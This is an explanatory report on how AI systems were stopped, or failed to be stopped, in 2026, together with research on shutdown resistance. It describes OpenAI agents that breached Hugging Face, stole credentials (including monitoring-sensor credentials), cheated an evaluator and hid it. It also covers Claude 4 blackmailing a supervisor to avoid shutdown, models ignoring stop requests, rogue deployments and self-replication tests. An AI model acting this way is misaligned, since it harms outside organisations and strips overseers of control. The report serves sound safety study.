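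Practising a full shutdown of a public service would interrupt customers' work, which is a fair reason not to do it often. Staff can practise much of the procedure with less disruption by cancelling a few agents' credentials every day, stopping an internal model once a month, and occasionally moving one region's customers to an earlier model while they shut down the newer one. These smaller exercises can miss faults that appear only when everything stops together, such as a tool for cancelling credentials that runs on the servers staff have just switched off. A company would need at least an occasional full rehearsal to find those faults, and the best time to hold one is before a new model has any customers.

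## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped in 2026

In 2026 several companies had to stop AI systems, whether or not they had rehearsed it. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users within hours of a government order. In July, Hugging Face ended an intrusion by OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. Other breaches were discovered only when someone reviewed old records, after the breaches had ended.

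### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

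On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. According to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The article also cites a source at Anthropic, who said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

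The directive barred only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access.

The withdrawal took about four hours and 40 minutes from the directive, or about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call. That is quick for a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it is good evidence that a developer can cut off public access at short notice. It is unclear how much of that time the engineers needed, because Anthropic's leaders were also disputing the order with officials. The withdrawal was an easy test in some respects, because nobody had to track down an agent across other people's computers and the weights could stay where they were.

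People still dispute whether the stop was justified. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a small number of minor, known flaws. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and fixed it or paused access.

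If Anthropic is right, the quickest large withdrawal of the year was a false alarm, and anyone designing a shutdown power has to expect that people will sometimes use it by mistake. If the government is right, the withdrawal shows the limits of voluntary action, because hours of persuasion failed and a legal order worked the same day.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 was less guarded than Fable 5, but it returned first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

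Before Fable's return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of gradual reopening as evidence comes in.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The two sides had no such scale on 12 June, and Anthropic wants a better way to argue about the next case. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Even for the most severe class, Anthropic promises only to begin "preliminary mitigations"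 immediately, which need not mean taking the model down.

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that the company complied under protest and that the request was based on voluntary agreements.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the July breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents stuck on them began looking for answers on computers unrelated to the test.

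OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents got into Hugging Face two weeks later.

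The decision of 27 June is the most instructive moment in the affair. The alarm had worked and the responders had found the right cause, but they seem to have had no rule that agents behaving this way were a reason to stop.

OpenAI did partly stop the agents a week later. Their activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, and the next day staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the following day, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. The leaders handling the outage had not known about the first board or grasped its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May. They closed the routes they knew of and restarted the evaluations before anyone understood what the agents had been doing.

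Once inside Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions, the last of them on 13 July, and the company estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. Because Hugging Face did not know the source of the intrusion, it could only defend its own machines and replace its own credentials.

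OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine underneath the test system.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted how OpenAI learned of its role in the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials its investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had stolen them. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible.

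Stopping the evaluation was not enough to contain the models. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A different internal model had already found material left behind by those agents and used it to regain administrator access, so switching off only the first group would not have solved the problem. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI ended training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic and which the earlier count had missed. Although OpenAI controlled the weights, it needed ten days from its own alarm to find every running copy it now knows of.

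Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review leaves out the decision of 27 June and the response that began on 19 July, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI can stop its agents. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but as a paid adviser. OpenAI's account is still credible because it reflects badly on the company. More information may come out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

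### Breaches that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' production systems.

Four breaches in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3 percent chance of seeing even one breach, so only automated monitoring of nearly everything could be expected to catch them. Anthropic deserves credit for searching its transcripts, but it did so because a competitor had had an accident, and searching old transcripts cannot stop a breach while it is happening.

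In early August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose such a breach. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) relays a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access after a testing contractor, Irregular, misconfigured its environment. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said it was the same type of mistake as in Anthropic's case, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

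That distinction matters for working out what to repair, though it matters little to the company whose systems the model changed. It also complicates stopping a run. When a contractor runs the test environment and the developer supplies the model, each can stop the run, so the plan has to specify in advance which of them monitors it and which ends it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, including sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Nolan, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety classifiers, and it was afterwards building real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier. The institute attributes the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours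 rather than 19 separate failures.

In October, Anthropic reported that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites, according to *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026). Dhar and Sedoc, who teach at New York University, call the actions illegal and see no obvious technical fix. They would rather regulate how people use AI systems than demand guarantees from the technology.

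### Where the time went

| Event | Who noticed | Who stopped it | How long it took | Procedure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic, on a government directive | About 4 hours 40 minutes from the directive | No dedicated legal procedure, and no tool for excluding users by nationality |
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation, 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool | Nobody; staff let it continue | No stop | An incident plan, but no clear rule on when to stop a run |
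| Agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Hugging Face's own security defences |
| Agents in OpenAI's network, 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool | OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stops, ten days to the last known copy | The same plan as on 27 June |
| Claude models in outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Nobody at Anthropic, which learned of the breaches later | Too late for a stop | Transcripts kept, but searched only after OpenAI's disclosure |

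As in the imaginary drill, the longest delays usually came before the shutdown itself. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the alarm of 19 July, and another five and a half hours passed before the first stops. In the Fable case, the two sides spent much of Friday arguing about whether there was any danger.

Restarting deserves as much attention as stopping. Fable came back after 19 days, with a new safeguard and a government review. OpenAI's evaluations resumed two days after the company took the crashed service offline, and the agents were on the internet again within about a day. A rule on who may approve a restart, and on what evidence, might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face even without better alarms.

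### The pauses and the 30-minute rule

In addition to shutting down the models involved, OpenAI paused training in August. It says it moved staff to security and alignment during the pause, which significantly set back its research. By late August some projects were slowly resuming, while others were on hold until controls improved. In September OpenAI halted training again, this time for 11 days, after another model had reached the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

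Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. At the end of August it said it had suspended external cyber evaluations. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some of its training.

We can learn little from these pauses about how the companies would act in an emergency. A company that pauses training in August because of a breach in July has had weeks to plan the pause, and it chooses the date, the scope and the conditions for starting again. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was easier still, since no customer depended on it yet.

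OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is the change most relevant to an emergency, because it reverses the default. On 27 June the responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to continue, which they could not have supplied because the alert was genuine.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July. If someone had received the alert as soon as it went off, the pause would have come at about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

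A group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over about 108 hours, an average of roughly 80 every half hour. Some would be harmless, but a single action can be enough to copy a file or create an account.

Much also depends on which alerts count as severe. In August, OpenAI was still developing its severity scale. Its technical report describes a protocol that will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return. The possible triggers include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents, so the warnings of May and June would probably qualify today. But a list written after an accident will naturally include the signs of that accident, so a harder test of the protocol would be a kind of alarm that isn't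 on the list.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in July and is now adding to it. Having the plan did not guarantee that the people who saw the early signs would use it, or even tell the people in charge.

### How often anyone stops harmful AI

A handful of incidents at famous companies may not be typical. Perez looked for a broader pattern in some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance, and he retained 1,213. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of these, or about 970 cases.

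He also asked what was missing in cases where a system could have been stopped but wasn't. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution able to use it. For physical harms, and for agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. This supports his view that no single remedy is enough, since some cases needed a court order and others needed better engineering.

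OpenAI's decision of 27 June does not fit either category well. The company owned the system and ran the evaluation, and a week later it showed that it could take part of the environment offline, but it had not judged the agents' behaviour serious enough. One case cannot overturn a pattern drawn from hundreds, but it suggests that dividing incidents inside a developer into law and technology may be too coarse.

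The 80 percent figure may overstate the share of incidents in which nobody stopped the system, because published accounts often concentrate on the harm and may not mention how the incident ended. Suppose people stopped the system in 40 percent of incidents, but the accounts mentioned only half of those stops. Two careful coders would then correctly find no stop in 80 percent of the accounts, although the true share of incidents without a stop was 60 percent.

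The way incidents are collected can bias the result in either direction. A collection of harmful incidents may leave out cases where a system was stopped before it did any harm, which makes stopping look rarer than it is. It also leaves out breaches that nobody noticed and therefore nobody stopped, which makes stopping look more common than it is. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed until the company searched its transcripts.

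Using two models from different laboratories protects against the quirks of either one, and fixing the protocol first keeps the researcher from adjusting it to suit the result. Neither precaution removes errors that the two models share. They may have learned from much of the same text, and if a company doesn't mention a shutdown, both could conclude that there was none. Deciding whether a stop would have been possible is even harder, because the coder must judge an event that never took place, often from a short description.

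The 80 percent suggests that stopping a harmful AI system is far from automatic, even though hardly any of the systems people use today could resist being stopped. It is not a failure rate for frontier developers, because the collection also covers AI harm in general.

### Two readings of the same year

On the favourable reading, the stops worked. Anthropic took a very popular model offline the same evening it received the order. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own staff and tools, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI shut down the models responsible, published an embarrassing chronology and changed its rules. Other developers checked their records.

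OpenAI's later tests of its public safeguards also support this reading. Running the model with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a factor of 100 or more. About 700 agents took part in the July attack. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to them, about seven would have remained. Seven would have been much easier to stop, but the agents passed their discoveries to one another, so even a few could have done a good deal of damage.

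The same events also support an unfavourable reading. The June withdrawal relied on an export control, a tool meant for a different purpose, and cut off people the order did not cover. The victim of the July breach noticed it before the company whose agents were responsible did. The rules that now look sensible came after the accident they might have prevented, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of them. Anthropic found its breaches by searching records, and more may remain in records that nobody has searched.

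The UN scientific panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about the OpenAI incident. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel noted that no human had directed the agents' individual steps, and that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel regarded the incident as an early warning of one way to lose control of AI. It also warned that safeguards designed today may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

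The panel's brief is compatible with the favourable reading. It can both be true that the stops of 2026 went tolerably well and that they reveal little about a more capable system, just as a fire brigade's record with kitchen fires reveals little about how it would cope with a burning refinery. The two readings do differ on what the companies have learned. Better alarms and a rule that favours stopping should help even against a more capable system, as long as the alarms still work.

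That condition was less secure in July than the outcome suggests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A tool of this kind had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to complete a hacking test. A system trying to avoid a shutdown would have had much more reason to try to use those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

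## Whether AI systems would resist being shut down

As far as anyone can tell, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete a test and were not trying to stay switched on. An ordinary off switch is enough for a system that does nothing to avoid it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that does not know people could switch it off and could not prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on its operators. If a system can interfere with its switch, the outcome also depends on what the system is trying to achieve, and the switch has to be much harder to defeat.

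### Why a system with a goal might avoid a shutdown

A machine could resist being shut down without fearing death, because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so plans that keep it running score better, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how a system behaves.

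*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait, so the person can switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

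Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action would be worth 10 points to the person and a 40 percent chance that it would be worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action would help or harm her, she will allow it only if it would help. Waiting is therefore worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. The extra 4 points come entirely from the person stopping the action when it would harm her.

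Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But the person's decision has to be informative. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 point, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

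Real people fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, in either direction. Waiting is still worth 5 points to the unsure robot, compared with 2 for acting at once. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 points and waiting only 8.5, so bypassing her is better. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad, so a robot with no doubts would bypass anyone who ever made a mistake.

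Resisting shutdown is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. They therefore recommend giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives, but developers shape today's models by training and cannot set that uncertainty directly. Their off-switch game also covers only one decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies players with private information, notes that a series of decisions may create new incentives to avoid shutdown.

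Thornley's version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proves three theorems about why this is hard:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent that is discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
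3. A patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now in order to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the loss it will accept.

For the second theorem, the least obvious one, Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts and always prefers more. Its life may be short or long, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent were indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, and also between that same short life and a long one with four. It would then have to be indifferent between three and four facts in a long life, but it prefers four. Each of the six short lives can therefore match at most one long life, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it cares whether the shutdown button is pressed.

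The proofs assume that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. They also assume that its preferences are consistent and do not change when another option becomes available. The second and third theorems add the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal. The first assumes that the agent has no objection to tampering itself and cares only about the results.

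Thornley has proved that agents which meet these conditions will often resist shutdown, not that AI systems in general will. A safe agent must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. On a first look, he found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate in a useful agent. He has since explored agents that have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins in a grid. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and chose between shorter and longer games almost at random. Thorstad objects that this randomness makes them less useful, because an agent choosing between two lengths passes up the longer game about half the time, however many extra coins it offers.

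Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when told to. Thorstad argues that an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. Thornley had argued that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but would not eat him, and that an agent that sometimes disobeys is similarly far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

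Much of this disagreement is about how systems behave in situations their training did not cover. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For every such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, they can construct others that fit the training just as well and favour carrying on, so the system is unlikely to shut down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that models carry lessons over to new cases, but only experiments can show whether a model trained to obey orders to stop will also obey them in new situations.

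### What the experiments measured

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told each model in a message that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

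The researchers had told the models to finish the problems but had not told them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work lowered the figure to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the researchers said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

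*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a higher figure, from a 2025 Palisade technical report. It reports more than 100,000 trials and says resistance reached 97 percent even under explicit instructions not to interfere. The two accounts may describe differently worded instructions, since small changes in wording had large effects.

A follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers found the same sensitivity. When they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the models. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made the models resist more after that explanation, so the result suggests that the original behaviour came mainly from confusion between two instructions. This is still a problem for operators, because a shutdown order that works only when worded perfectly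 is unreliable in an emergency.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 4 received fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic found blackmail or similar behaviour in every model it tested, including other companies' models. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding the opposite. But the test measured behaviour in an invented situation with an obvious threat available to the model, so it is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

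Another 2026 test looked for self-preservation in models' judgement. *Existential Indifference* describes how Matteo Migliarini and colleagues asked models to decide whether a newer system should replace an older one, casting each model first as the older system and then as the newer. They inferred a bias if a model invented switching costs in the first role and dismissed the same costs in the second. The test measures a model's advice, not its actions, but an operator who relied on biased advice might never order the shutdown.

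The newest experiment, reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), has the most realistic setting. The team, which includes Thornley, took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off partway and inserted a request to stop. Seven models then had to respond as if the work were their own. The 63,000 trials used six kinds of request and recordings from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with coding agents. A model could have a digital signature checked to confirm that the request came from its operator.

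With that check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without any means of checking. In a third test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files or database results that the agent read while working, where the correct response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results show a connection between failing to stop when the models should and stopping when they should not.

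| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

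When the models couldn't check whether a request to stop was real, Gemini obeyed nearly all the real requests but also most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but failed to stop for almost a quarter of the real requests. With the signature check, Fable 5 stopped every time. Much of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion of messages that anyone could have sent, and operators can reduce it by authenticating their orders.

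Confirming that a request is genuine doesn't prevent every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had received that confirmation. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its spending limit as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

An operator might not notice such a failure at once. In the runs without a signature check, 77 percent of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An alarm triggered only by refusals would have missed most of the failures.

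Small percentages also matter when there are many agents. If an operator sent a stop request to 700 agents, about as many as took part in the July attack, about two would keep running at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Terminal-Bench, and about 82 at Qwen's. But disobeying the request would not prevent the operator from cutting the agents off at the server, whereas the models in Palisade's experiment got past the shutdown mechanism itself.

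Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate, from zero to one, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of genuine use. The results from the developers' sessions are therefore the most credible, and they are fairly reassuring. Four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped in all 3,000 of their trials, although those trials came from only 50 sessions.

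### What a resisting system could achieve

A system that tries to avoid shutdown is much more dangerous if it can keep itself running somewhere its operator can't reach. The best independent evidence on this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them.

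METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and remove them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

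METR acknowledges that its report has weaknesses. A company could have withdrawn at any point without the public knowing, and companies could remove information they did not want published. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, partly to preserve its working relationships. These arrangements probably made the report more favorable to the companies, so they are no reason to think METR exaggerated what the agents could do.

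OpenAI was unaware of the July breach at the time. The breach looks like the small kind of rogue deployment, but the agents still depended on a model running on OpenAI's servers.

A model that could copy itself to other computers would remove that dependence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

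AISI nevertheless judged that these models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. If a model had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The models were also weaker at the later steps, installing a copy and keeping it running, than at obtaining money and computing power.

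The results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In an earlier round of RepliBench, AISI reported that the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. A model that succeeds on 7 percent of its tries would meet that standard. In the real world, a cloud company or a bank might notice one of the failed attempts.

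AISI also said there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But these findings are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at hacking and at long tasks, so the findings no longer show what the best models cannot do.

### Bad instructions and bad engineering

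Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that this is strong evidence that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The models Palisade tested were solving maths problems, and continuing to work harmed nobody. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, one of the 13 models tested, and he reads many of the other models' results as evidence against a general tendency to resist. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study.

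The ShutdownMod results partly address that last warning, since a different team using different tasks also found models that failed to stop. They also support Thorstad's main point, because models failed to stop far less often when the order was clear and they could verify it. Under those conditions, Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests, almost always stopped. The tests differ too much to prove that xAI fixed the problem, but the contrast fits the view in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that resistance depends on how a company trains its models and is not inherent in the technology.

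Gary McGraw, the security researcher who blamed the Hugging Face breach on a badly engineered sandbox, thinks companies mislead the public by describing models in human terms, as though they escape or lie. According to The Indian Express, he attributes any harm to how people built and deployed the models. The investigation of the breach gives him some support, since it doesn't suggest that the agents were mainly trying to preserve themselves. Perez reports that METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software that graded them worked.

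But McGraw's explanation doesn't make the breach less worrying. The damage required both a badly built sandbox and a model capable enough to exploit it. A weaker model might never have found a way out to break into another company. The victim is also no better off if the agents were only trying to pass a test. As models improve, they will find flaws that earlier models missed, so a sandbox that was good enough last year may not be good enough now.

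McGraw rejects the idea of a machine with its own will, but his criticism of the sandbox strengthens part of the case against the developers. If the engineering was at fault, a company placed a highly capable hacking system in a sandbox that a realistic test might have shown to be inadequate. Anyone who agrees with him about the sandbox has a good reason to demand that companies test the next one.

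The right remedy still depends on why a model resists shutdown. Better instructions and signed orders should help if the model misreads an order or treats it as possibly fake. A better sandbox should help if the model looks for shortcuts in a test. Neither would be enough for a system that pursued its own continued operation, because it would look for ways around the shutdown itself.

### Present systems and later ones

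The experiments give no evidence that today's leading models generally try to avoid being shut down, but they do show that models obey too unreliably for a shutdown mechanism to depend on obedience alone. Operators also need to be able to cut agents off using systems the agents cannot alter. METR's evidence from early 2026 suggests that this would be enough to end a rogue deployment once someone has found it.

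Thornley's theorems suggest that future agents may become harder to shut down as companies make them more discriminating and more patient, qualities that customers pay for. METR's forecast concerns the ability to resist shutdown, and the trend in AISI's tests is consistent with it. Thorstad's objection concerns motive, since a system could be able to resist and still have no reason to. Nobody has yet observed a system that had both a lasting aim of avoiding shutdown and the ability to survive a determined attempt to stop it.

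Existing tests might not reveal such a system if it appeared. Biyani and colleagues note that ShutdownMod begins only when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as perfectly obedient. Their trials also cover only goals the researchers supplied, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. Partly for this reason, some researchers think nobody can fully test a shutdown switch in advance.

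Biyani and colleagues suggest two ways to narrow the gap. Researchers could put the shutdown mechanism inside the test environment, as Palisade did, and see whether agents tamper with it before anyone asks them to stop. They could also run the trials on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. If the tests missed resistance that had been trained into a model, finding none in an ordinary model would be much weaker evidence that it wouldn't resist.

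## Whether the law should require a shutdown capability

Operators need a way to cut off an AI system without its cooperation, but few laws require one. Perez searched forty AI laws, standards and company policies for provisions on stopping a system. Seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system that is already running.

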